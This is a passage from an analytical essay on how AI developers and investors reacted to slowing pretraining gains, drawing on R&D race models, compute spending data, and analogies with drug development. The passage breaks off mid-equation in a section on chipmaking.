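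The number of capable competitors didn't shrink. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a score of 150. By the end of April 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba had reached that score, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, was a tenth of a point short. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had come within two points of it, with less than a tenth of the training compute by Epoch AI's rough estimates.

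Followers also became more serious commercial rivals. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. So the leaders may have pulled slightly further ahead, as Amodei expected, but several companies could still build good reasoning models almost two years later.

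However, a new method does not necessarily change who is in front. OpenAI had led in pretraining and was also first with o1. A lead in the old method partly carries over when the new one builds on it. In this case, the new method increased the number of competitors and helped followers stay close. It may also have raised total spending if R1 convinced others that reasoning training was feasible. That would be the good-news effect Choi described.

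### Followers take bigger gambles

A competitor that is losing has less to lose from failure. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader of a race picks a safe technology and the follower a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* reaches the same conclusion about followers, and also finds that the leader invests more. If a slowdown makes it seem that followers can't catch up by scaling, they might fund ideas they would otherwise have ignored.

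Followers also have a reason to avoid the leader's method even when it is better. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) assumes that two firms on the same path succeed or fail together. Suppose the leader's path has a 50% chance of success in each period and another path has a 40% chance. A follower on the leader's path never closes the gap. On the other path, it has a 20% chance of gaining a step, which happens if it succeeds and the leader fails, and a 30% chance of losing one. The follower may prefer the worse path, even though it falls further behind on average, because only that path gives it a chance to catch up.

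The leader in this model would like to copy the follower, much as the leading boat in a two-boat race mirrors the turns of the boat behind. Each firm therefore has to make its choices hard to predict. Cabral suspects that the best strategy is more complicated with three or more competitors, as it is in sailing, and AI has many more than two. The firms' budgets in his model are also fixed, so it predicts more varied research but no increase in total spending.

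Models with fixed budgets also rule out quitting, but *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) allows it. In Liu's model, the follower pays to stay in the race and can take a gamble that may move it forwards or backwards. It drops out if it is too far behind, but before that point it always gambles, however poor the odds. When the follower is close to quitting, the leader may gamble too in the hope of making it quit, if the gamble has a better average return than the safe choice.

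In Liu's model, the gap at which a follower gives up depends on the size of the prize relative to the cost of staying in the race. If the slowdown shrinks the prize or makes progress more expensive, followers quit at a smaller gap, so the desperate phase covers a narrower range of gaps. Followers should gamble most when the slowdown hurts their prospects on the old route without shrinking the prize.

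DeepSeek, by contrast, followed OpenAI onto a route that had just worked. The follower in Cabral's model can't learn from the leader's success because both firms choose their paths at the same time. When followers can copy a success within months, a long shot is less attractive. Ilya Sutskever's start-up is a better example of a follower looking for a different method, but he had argued that pretraining was reaching its limits for everyone, which gave him a reason to want an alternative whether or not he was behind.

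Bold bets mostly reduce spending on the leader's route without changing total spending. They can also shorten the time that competitors stay close. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) gives a condition under which both players take risks while neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant. Followers might take similar gambles with safety, but these models cover only the choice of research.

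### The contest moves to products

If nobody can build a much better model, companies can still compete to make models cheaper, more useful and more widely used. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, applied this idea to the United States and China in November 2024, shortly after the first reports of a slowdown. American export controls kept the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, but those chips mattered most for pretraining, so the controls would hinder them less if larger pretraining runs stopped being worth their cost. OpenAI's o1 also suggested that demand would shift from training towards inference, where Xu thought the most powerful training chips were less important.

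Competition would then move to applications, where Xu thought Chinese companies might have a small advantage. He cited Kai-fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.ai, who argued that Chinese engineers would work long hours to lower the cost of inference and that China's mobile internet boom had produced many good product managers. Xu considered this theory unproven and still thought scaling was unlikely to reach its limit soon.

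The same essay predicts that the rivalry between the two governments would cool, at least for a time. American support for export controls and new power plants drew on the fear that China might be the first to build an AI that could improve itself. If such an AI is further away than people thought, that fear becomes less urgent. A slowdown could therefore make companies compete harder for customers while easing the rivalry between governments.

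Two months later, Amodei drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek's success. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. The United States would have those chips, so the outcome depended on whether China could get them too. He thought a close Chinese competitor made export controls more important. He and Xu differ mainly over how soon such AI might arrive. A small gap is alarming if that AI is near, but normal in a competitive industry if it is decades away.

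In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, wrote on X that the leading models were clustering around similar levels of performance and that companies kept overtaking one another. He saw this as evidence against the prediction that one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, and he welcomed vigorous competition between five American companies. Similar performance among several competitors doesn't rule out a runaway lead later, and Sacks acknowledged that the situation might change.

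AI companies were competing strongly on price by mid-2026. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median leading open model cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, and that the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less. But a slowdown can't explain this competition, because models were improving quickly at the time. Companies that cut prices also earn less from each sale, so they may have to spend less on frontier research even as they compete harder for customers.

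Competition over products is likely to draw in more companies, since they can compete without the largest training runs. It could raise or lower total spending on the race's original goal. Spending on pretraining should fall if companies move staff and chips to applications. A company in a hurry to launch may also shorten its safety tests.

### Why a slowdown might cool the race

The simplest reason to expect less racing is that each dollar of research buys less. Amodei gives an illustrative curve on which a $1 million model solves 20% of important programming tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Suppose each percentage point is worth $10 million to the developer. It should then spend about $87 million, because each dollar beyond that returns less than a dollar. If a better method makes training twice as efficient, the best budget is still $87 million, and the developer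 gets a model that solves another 6% of the tasks. This fits Amodei's observation that companies spend their savings on better models.

A slowdown has a different effect because it flattens the curve. If each tenfold increase in spending adds only 10 percentage points instead of 20, the best budget falls to about $43 million. Spending could still stay high if the last few points are worth much more than the first, for instance because customers pay a high premium for the best model.

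A slowdown may also delay the very capable AI that developers are racing to build. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that people who expected such AI soon because pretraining kept improving should expect it later if pretraining has stalled. One reader objected that GPT-4.5's disappointing performance was weak evidence about further scaling, because by their calculation the data centres planned for 2028 to 2030 would allow over a hundred times more training compute than it used. Another objected that pretraining only has to improve enough for reasoning training to produce models that can automate AI research. The renewed fall in pretraining loss in 2026 supports the first objection.

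Delay matters more when the cost of capital is high. In the earlier one-route example, success brought 100 billion dollars immediately. The table shows what that prize is worth on the day of the technical success if the money arrives years later, and the level of belief at which firms then quit.

| Yearly cost of finance | Paid after 3 years | Paid after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74 billion (quit at 0.27) | 45 billion (quit at 0.45) |
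| 20% | 55 billion (quit at 0.36) | 20 billion (quit at 0.99) |

A higher required return or a later payoff makes firms less patient. With both, they continue only if they are almost certain that the route works. Investors who hear of a slowdown may well demand a higher return just as the payoff is delayed. But if the prize is 1,000 billion dollars, even in the worst case firms don't quit until they put the probability that the route works at only 0.10, so bad news about timing will do little to discourage a company that expects an enormous prize.

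More expensive finance doesn't always reduce research, either. In an earlier version of their study, Aghion and colleagues predicted that firms may innovate more under pressure from debt, especially if they face little competition, and found support for this in the British patent data. These were established companies with products to improve. An AI developer that depends on new investment to pay for its next training run is less able to respond by innovating more.

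Competitors might also stop believing that one winner will take everything. In Doraszelski's model, both firms do less research as the amount the loser can earn by imitating the winner rises. If imitation is free and immediate, each firm would rather wait for the other to pay for the discovery. R1's quick imitation of o1 should therefore have reduced the fear of losing. This will do little to reassure a company that fears a self-improving AI, because it expects that nobody will have time to copy the winner of the last race.

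## What did AI companies and investors do when pretraining gains slowed?

None of the leading developers left the race in the two years after the reports of November 2024. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) continued pretraining, moved computing power into reasoning training and inference, and spent more overall. Several smaller companies stopped training frontier models, most of them before the reports came out.

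### Where the computing power went

The most detailed breakdown of a leading developer's computing budget is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI worked from press reports of figures that OpenAI showed investors that September: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and a $1 billion charge for research whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. If that period was two years, as Epoch AI assumed, OpenAI spent $2 billion on research in 2024 and $5 billion on research and development (R&D) in total.

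Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget went into the training runs that produced its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the 9.6%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. At $2.25 per chip per hour, running 60,000 chips for 120 days would have cost about $390 million. By that estimate, cancelling GPT-4.5 would have freed less than 8% of the R&D computing budget.

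OpenAI's experiments covered both pretraining and reasoning, but it has not said how it divided them. A company can therefore shift from one to the other with little change in its accounts. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Final training runs took 22.6% of R&D computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. A follower should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders what works, so final runs should take a larger share of its computing. Only MiniMax's share fits that idea, and it falls to about 12% if its video models are left out.

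The split between R&D and inference is easier to see. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI with Epoch AI's figures for three other companies.

| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
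| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

OpenAI's inference share has probably risen since. Transformer cites an estimate of 44% from 2025, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why smarter AI models could drive up compute prices 10x* (2026) puts it at around half or more by August 2026. The increase came partly from reasoning models writing longer answers and partly from the growing number of customers. Google's figures are similarly ambiguous. It said in May 2025 that its products were processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times as many as a year earlier, but it has not published a split between training and inference.

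Developers don't want inference to crowd out model development. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that a company spending most of its computing power on inference is in effect declaring that progress has stalled and that it now runs a cloud business. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in a May 2026 interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, that the company reserves a minimum amount of computing power for developing models, even if that makes it harder to serve customers.

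By August 2026 the trend may have reversed. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) that the leading developers were using 50% of their computing power for research, 10% for developing models and 40% for inference. He thought the R&D share had been growing for about three months, because Anthropic kept adding chips while its revenue stopped accelerating. But revenue could also have slowed because customers went elsewhere. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, says the company struggled that summer relative to OpenAI.

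xAI made the clearest shift toward reinforcement learning in training. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning took 1% to 30% as much computing power as training the models they were built on. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published a comparable split for their 2026 models.

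Limited computing capacity, as well as disappointment, was a reason to delay a bigger pretraining run. Even a company with complete faith in pretraining might have waited for more data centres. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 operations, the size that the earlier trend implied for GPT-5, would have occupied around half of them for three months. Josh You said that this "would be pretty irresponsible" when OpenAI also needed the chips for customers and experiments.

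Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, expected companies to resume scaling pretraining once the returns to reasoning fell to the level of pretraining's, as the firms did in the earlier two-route example. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that companies' chip stocks were growing faster than their training runs, which left them room to scale up again. Pretraining loss began falling quickly again in 2026.

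### Why a data centre can change jobs

Developers could quickly switch from pretraining to reasoning training and inference because all three run on the same kinds of chip. All three consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, but they differ in how much data the chips have to exchange.

During pretraining, thousands of chips each process a different batch of text, work out how the parameters should change, and combine their results before starting the next step. One slow connection holds up the whole run, so developers prefer to keep the chips on one site with a very fast network. Inference, which is running the model to answer a question, needs only enough chips to hold one copy of it, and separate copies don't have to communicate. In reasoning training, the model attempts a problem many times, which is inference, and the parameter updates that follow work much as in pretraining.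 Rao describes reasoning training as "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function".

A site built for pretraining can therefore do the other two jobs, but many small sites built for inference can't easily be combined for a large pretraining run. However, chips that can train a very large model together may still be slow and expensive at serving it if they have little memory. This gave developers another reason to keep their models fairly small in 2025.

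Even without a slowdown, the largest developers had to find uses other than pretraining for most of their chips. Dylan Patel says that pretraining Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts of computing capacity for about two months, when the company had several thousand. Anthropic switches chips between jobs from hour to hour. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the company schedules training around peak customer hours to save money. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's software for assigning work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD took years to build. A smaller company without such software would find it harder to switch chips between jobs.

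SpaceX rents data centres to a rival, Anthropic. According to its share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of its two large sites in the Memphis area, while Anthropic rented capacity at both. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Techopedia quotes an Anthropic executive announcing that Claude would soon be running inference, which means answering users' questions, at a site that xAI built to train its own models.

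Activant Capital, an investment firm, says more than half the chips at CoreWeave, a company that rents out data centres, now run inference. It also estimates that inference takes about two thirds of all AI computing, up from a third in 2023. Because the same chips can be used for pretraining and inference, an AI company with its own data centres could change its approach much more cheaply than, say, a drug company whose laboratories suit only one kind of drug. The AI company could also keep buying chips without first deciding whether pretraining would recover.

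### Who stopped training frontier models

Six well-known start-ups gave up competing to train the most capable general models in 2024 and early 2025.

| Company | When | What happened | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (US) | March 2024 | Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff | A new focus on business customers |
| Adept (US) | June 2024 | Amazon hired most of its team | Raising money for its own models would take too much attention |
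| Character.AI (US) | August 2024 | Google hired its founders, and it turned to other companies' models | Frontier training cost too much for a start-up |
| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | September 2024 | It turned to software that helps organisations use AI models | Having a European language model wasn't enough of a business |
| 01.ai (China) | January 2025 | It moved pretraining staff to a joint laboratory with Alibaba | Only large companies could afford the biggest models |
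| Baichuan (China) | Spring 2025 | It narrowed its work to medicine | It had spread itself over too many businesses |

Four of the six start-ups had left before the slowdown made headlines, so the news can't have caused their exits. Most of the stated reasons are about money. The earlier one-route model treats this as a rise in the cost of continuing, which can drive out a firm that still believes in the method. The cost was rising because richer companies expected larger models to be worth paying for, so the scaling race drove these start-ups out while it was at full speed.

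Companies don't always give their real reasons, and may cite cost rather than admit that their models weren't good enough, so the buyers' actions are more informative. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and Google's deal with Character.AI was reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The buyers were paying largely for people who knew how to build large models, which would have been odd if the industry had lost faith in such models. Many of those people continued the same work for a richer employer, so the total effort put into building large models probably didn't fall, even though the number of competitors did.

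The two Chinese exits came after the reports, and doubts about scaling may have played a part. But both companies could also now download DeepSeek's V3 and R1 instead of training their own models. 01.ai later sold business services built on DeepSeek's models, and Baichuan built a later medical model on Alibaba's Qwen. A small company can lose its reason to pretrain when a competitor gives away an equally good model, even if pretraining still works well.

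Amazon made a partial retreat much later. Fortune (2025) reported in December 2025 that Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on advanced AI, was leaving after two years of press coverage describing that work as behind its competitors. PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* reports that in July 2026 Amazon cut jobs in the division and closed AGI Lab, the research group it had formed around Adept's team. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* calls this a retreat, but although Amazon left several product lines, it stayed in the race by putting its remaining effort into a single new frontier model.

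*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Amazon and Microsoft have both said they are comfortable with other companies taking the lead. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and earn money by supplying computing power, so a rival's victory would harm them less than a company with only its own model to sell. Microsoft still went on to train its own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1.

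SpaceX has another profitable fallback, which is renting out its chips. Dwarkesh Patel says Google pays it $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, about twice the usual market price for short-term rental. Dylan Patel says SpaceX and Meta can now choose between using their chips for their own models and renting them to a company that earns more from them. The rental income could tempt a weak developer to leave the race, but only because demand for AI is strong.

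Some companies also slowed down in 2026 for reasons unrelated to poor returns. Siegler describes OpenAI and Anthropic holding back models over safety concerns that summer, and OpenAI pausing some development. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as implying that Anthropic would slow down for long only as part of an industry-wide effort.

### New laboratories and Meta's second attempt

While those start-ups left, investors put billions of dollars into new laboratories. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, raised $1 billion that September, and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs in March 2026. In early 2026 David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo,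 was reportedly seeking a similar sum for Ineffable Intelligence.

Not all of these companies are betting against pretraining. Thinking Machines began by selling tools for adapting existing language models, while AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have more clearly chosen other methods. AMI Labs works on "world models", which learn to predict how physical situations develop, and Ineffable Intelligence wants its systems to learn mainly from their own experience through reinforcement learning. Safe Superintelligence has said little about its methods.

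These founders had their ideas before the slowdown, though it may have helped them raise money. LeCun had argued for years that language models would not reach human-level intelligence, and Sutskever had raised his first $1 billion two months before the slowdown made headlines. His company's reported valuation then rose from $5 billion to $32 billion by the following April, although it had no product. Investors may have become more interested in alternatives to scaling, or they may simply have been willing to pay a high price to back any famous AI researcher.

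These four companies' funding totals about $7 billion. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion, and OpenAI announced a $110 billion round early in 2026. Investors put some money into other routes, but far more into companies that combined pretraining with reasoning.

Meta spent much more on AI after its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025 and it postponed the largest of them, Behemoth. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI developers, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence group. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* compares the pay packages that year to those of professional athletes.

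Meta's investment in Scale also disrupted its competitors' supply of training data. SemiAnalysis says Scale earned more than $1.4 billion in 2024 from work for many AI developers. After the deal, several of them mostly stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were asking for.

Of the big companies' responses, Meta's looks most like a race intensified by bad news, though the news was mainly about Meta itself. Its rivals had good reasoning models by then, so Llama 4's reception was more a sign that Meta was behind than that the technology was stuck. Mark Zuckerberg said that summer that superintelligence was coming into sight. In September he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. Meta fits Doraszelski's model of a follower that spends heavily to catch up well. The fear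 of losing, which can keep a firm on a doubtful route, also fits well, and neither explanation requires a slowdown in the technology itself.

### How investors reacted

Nvidia sells most of the chips used in AI, so its share price is a rough guide to how much computing power investors expect developers to buy. The November 2024 reports that pretraining gains were slowing did not cause a dramatic fall in the price. But on 27 January 2025, as investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1 model, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

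The fall came after good news about the technology. R1 seemed cheap to build, and investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that day that cheaper AI would instead lead people to use much more of it. By July Nvidia had recovered and become the first company worth $4 trillion.

The four largest spenders on data centres didn't cut back either. The middle column below shows the plans they announced or confirmed in the two weeks after Nvidia's fall. The last column comes from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

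| Company | Capital spending planned for 2025 | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $100 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | about $75 billion | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $80 billion (year to June 2025) | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | up to $145 billion |
| Total | about $320 billion | up to about $740 billion |

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent more in 2025 than they had planned. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) puts their spending that year at about $410 billion. Their plans for 2026 also grew during the year. Dylan Patel's interviewer had earlier cited a SemiAnalysis forecast of $600 billion in total. That would rent nearly 50 gigawatts of computing capacity for a year, far more than the companies could switch on in 2026, so much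 of the spending must be for later years.

These totals are a poor measure of the race because the four companies also use their data centres for advertising, video, online shopping and ordinary cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Dylan Patel says about a third of the new capacity in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers' own spending is a better measure. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024.

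Anthropic has committed even more relative to its income. Forlini reports that it has agreed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing in future years. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, which is about what Forlini's figure comes to when the SpaceX contracts and data-centre leases he lists separately are added. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing.

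Lenders have been more cautious than share buyers. Epoch AI explains that lenders would normally charge a company as young as Anthropic a higher rate, because they can't tell how it would cope with a change in technology or competition. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, have agreed to cover part of the losses if payments on certain deals stop. These guarantees make the loans cheaper. Without such partners, a developer's financing costs would be closer to the high costs that made firms in the previous section's example quit early.

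### How much of this was a response to bad news?

News of progress in reasoning models came too close to the reports of slowing pretraining gains for anyone to measure their effects separately. OpenAI released o1 two months before the reports about Orion. Within three months after those reports, OpenAI announced o3 and DeepSeek released R1.

Companies and investors made a few funding and spending decisions between the first reports of a slowdown and the release of R1. Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic on 22 November, xAI announced $6 billion from investors on 23 December, and Microsoft published its $80 billion plan on 3 January. The people who made these decisions had probably read that scaling was slowing, but they also knew about o1 and had probably begun negotiating before the reports appeared.

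Customer demand may also have driven the spending. Dwarkesh Patel says Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years, while developers' computing power typically only tripled each year. Epoch AI says Anthropic bought more chips because demand for its models was growing. By 2026 Anthropic was close to covering its research costs from sales, so it had little reason to quit. Mowshowitz notes that in the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

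The spending plans for 2026 are even weaker evidence of how companies react to a slowdown, because pretraining was improving quickly again by the time companies were revising those plans upwards. Only decisions made between late 2024 and early 2026 can be responses to disappointing pretraining, and some of those carried out contracts that companies had signed earlier.

A public loss of confidence in pretraining was not enough to end the race when another method was working and customers were buying. If companies had cut their total research while reasoning was producing good results, that would have counted against the earlier theory of redirection. Instead, OpenAI's computing budget more than doubled in 2025, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that most of Anthropic's computing budget went to research and development. Investors also didn't treat pretraining as the only thing worth funding.

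It is much harder to show that the slowdown made companies spend more. If bad news drove the increase, the companies with the worst pretraining results should have raised their spending most. But Alphabet, which had announced some of the best pretraining results by the end of 2025, increased its planned spending by a factor of 2.7 between the two sets of plans, compared with 2.1 to 2.3 for the other three. The comparison is rough, since Alphabet started from a lower level than Amazon or Microsoft and serves many cloud customers, but it does not support the idea that disappointment was the main cause. Perhaps the companies would have spent even more if pretraining had never slowed.

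Nobody has yet seen how developers behave when gains from pretraining and reasoning stall together, or when customers stop buying. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company must keep paying for most of its computing power. A discouraged company with fixed contracts saves little by leaving its chips idle, so it would probably keep using them or rent them out. It would first cut agreements it can end quickly, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX.

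## How have races in other fields responded to bad news?

AI companies got good and bad news at almost the same time, so we can't tell from their record what bad news does by itself. Other fields have had many more disappointments, some with exact dates. Drug development has the best records, because companies have to register trials publicly and usually announce when they give up on a drug.

### When a rival's drug fails

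*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger 2021) followed about 10,600 drug projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. A project is one drug for one disease, so a company testing the same drug against two cancers has two projects. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. About a third of projects go on to phase III, the last stage of testing, and 16% reach approval.

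When a drug fails, the news can be good or bad for a company developing a rival drug. If both drugs treat the same disease, the company can hope for a larger share of the market. If both act on the body in the same way, for instance by blocking the same enzyme, the company's own drug now looks more likely to fail too. Krieger sorted rivals' failures by whether the two drugs shared a disease, a mechanism or both, then compared how often companies ended projects in the six months after each kind of failure with how often they ended projects of the same age, for the same disease, without such news.

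| What the failed drug had in common with the project | Change in the rate at which companies ended the project |
|---|---|
| Disease and mechanism | up 109% |
| Mechanism only | up 17% |
| Disease only | no significant change |

When a competitor failed, rivals usually responded more to the technical warning than to the reduced competition. In the spring of 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained by buying a company for $1.25 billion.

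Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, without either company learning from the other. Krieger checked this by looking only at young projects, whose first phase II trial had probably not finished, and found effects of about the same size. Companies also didn't start ending projects more often before the rival's announcement.

Companies ended only about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so even if that rate doubled, about 95 out of 100 projects would survive the six months after the worst kind of news. By Krieger's rough estimate, companies would have ended only 5% fewer projects if they had learned nothing from rivals' failures, though that difference still amounts to more than $2 billion of research money.

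Some companies reacted differently from the average. When few others were developing drugs for the same disease, a company was significantly more likely to continue after a rival with a different mechanism failed. It could now hope to have the market almost to itself, as in a war of attrition. Companies with drugs in phase III did not respond to phase II failures, probably because their own results were more informative.

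When a drug failed against another disease, companies testing the same mechanism ended projects 88% more often if few others were testing it, but only 16% more often if many were. Krieger suggests that companies with many rivals could expect further results soon, so they had less reason to act on a single failure.

The leading AI companies sell similar products and pretrain their models in similar ways, so a rival's failed pretraining run resembles the failures that drug companies took most seriously. But AI companies don't have to announce such failures. OpenAI didn't publish its pretraining losses until two years after the first reports about Orion. Companies with large training runs may also trust their own results more than a rival's, as drug companies with phase III trials seem to have done.

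Krieger's study also counts abandoned projects, and a company that ends one project may put the money into another drug for the same disease. Switching should be easier for an AI company, which can reuse its chips.

### Alzheimer's research after the amyloid failures

For years, most late-stage research on Alzheimer's disease targeted amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. The results were very poor. *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics* cites a failure rate of 99.6% for Alzheimer's drugs between 2002 and 2012.

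Companies responded to these failures in different ways. Das and Klein mention that Pfizer left the field altogether in January 2018. According to *Advances in the treatment of Alzheimer's disease*, Eli Lilly, Merck and Johnson & Johnson gave up only particular approaches, mainly BACE inhibitors, which block an enzyme the body uses to make amyloid. In the terms of the earlier models, Pfizer exited and the other three abandoned one route.

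More bad news came on 21 March 2019, when the team testing aducanumab, an antibody that removes amyloid, announced that its two large trials had met their criterion for futility, meaning they were unlikely to succeed. *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline 2020* (Sabbagh, 2020) says that companies that had invested heavily in amyloid then had to consider whether it was still a workable target. By the end of the year, developers had abandoned five BACE inhibitors.

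But on 22 October Biogen, the company behind aducanumab, announced that one of the two trials had succeeded after all, and Sabbagh says the field revived overnight. American regulators controversially approved the drug in 2021, and Biogen later withdrew it. *Repurposed drug prioritization pipeline for a multi‐arm platform trial* uses the episode to illustrate how hard such treatments are to develop.

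Two other antibodies against amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, won approval in 2023 and 2024. They slow the disease but do not stop it. *Beyond the Cochrane review* points out that before 2022, every potential treatment aimed at amyloid had failed to show a significant clinical benefit, and researchers still disagree about how much patients gain from the approved ones.

Pfizer left a few years before drugs based on amyloid reached patients. Its decision may still have been reasonable, since a firm can sensibly quit while an approach still has some chance of working, and Pfizer had many other diseases to spend its money on. Staying did not guarantee success either. *Sustaining Drug Discovery Amid the Limits of Alzheimer's Disease Immunotherapies* lists three terminated trials of gantenerumab, Roche's antibody against amyloid, although Lilly is still testing a newer one, remternetug.

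The failures of BACE inhibitors were also weaker evidence against targeting amyloid than they seemed. Those drugs reduce the production of new amyloid, while the approved antibodies clear existing plaques. Companies that treated all amyloid drugs as one approach would have concluded too much from the BACE failures. AI companies face the same difficulty in judging a disappointing model like GPT-4.5.

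The number of Alzheimer's drugs in trials did not fall after Pfizer left. Cummings, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Alzheimer's disease drug development pipeline*, counted 132, with more in every phase of testing than in 2018. There were 143 in January 2022, according to *Tau and neuroinflammation in Alzheimer's disease*. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026) reports 35% more drugs and 40% more trials than a decade earlier.

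Research also spread to other targets. In January 2022, 17% of the drugs meant to change the course of the disease targeted amyloid, 19% targeted inflammation, 16% aimed to protect nerve cells and the connections between them, and 11% targeted tau, a protein that forms tangles inside brain cells.

Interest in the old amyloid route seems to have grown again after it produced approved treatments. UNLV's *Alzheimer’s Drug Development Pipeline Shows Impressive Growth and Diversity of Therapies* reports that amyloid drugs make up 18% of all drugs in trials in 2026. That is nearly 30 drugs, up from 20 in January 2022.

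These counts don't measure money or effort. In 2026, 35% of the drugs in trials were already approved for other conditions, and such drugs are usually cheaper to test than new ones. The number of drugs could therefore grow even if large companies cut their budgets. But the figures show that drug development continued despite a long series of failures with the main approach.

Alzheimer's research and AI both offer several possible routes to a very large reward. About 7.4 million Americans aged 65 and over have Alzheimer's. But a company developing its first Alzheimer's drug may wait a decade or more for any income from it, while AI companies sell each model as they develop the next. Drug companies can also move their money to many other diseases, while AI developers have few comparable alternatives. Both differences make AI companies less likely to leave their field than drug companies are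 to leave Alzheimer's research.

### What chipmakers did when smaller transistors stopped getting faster

For about three decades, chipmakers made processors faster by making transistors smaller. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why this worked so well. The power that a transistor uses is roughly

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

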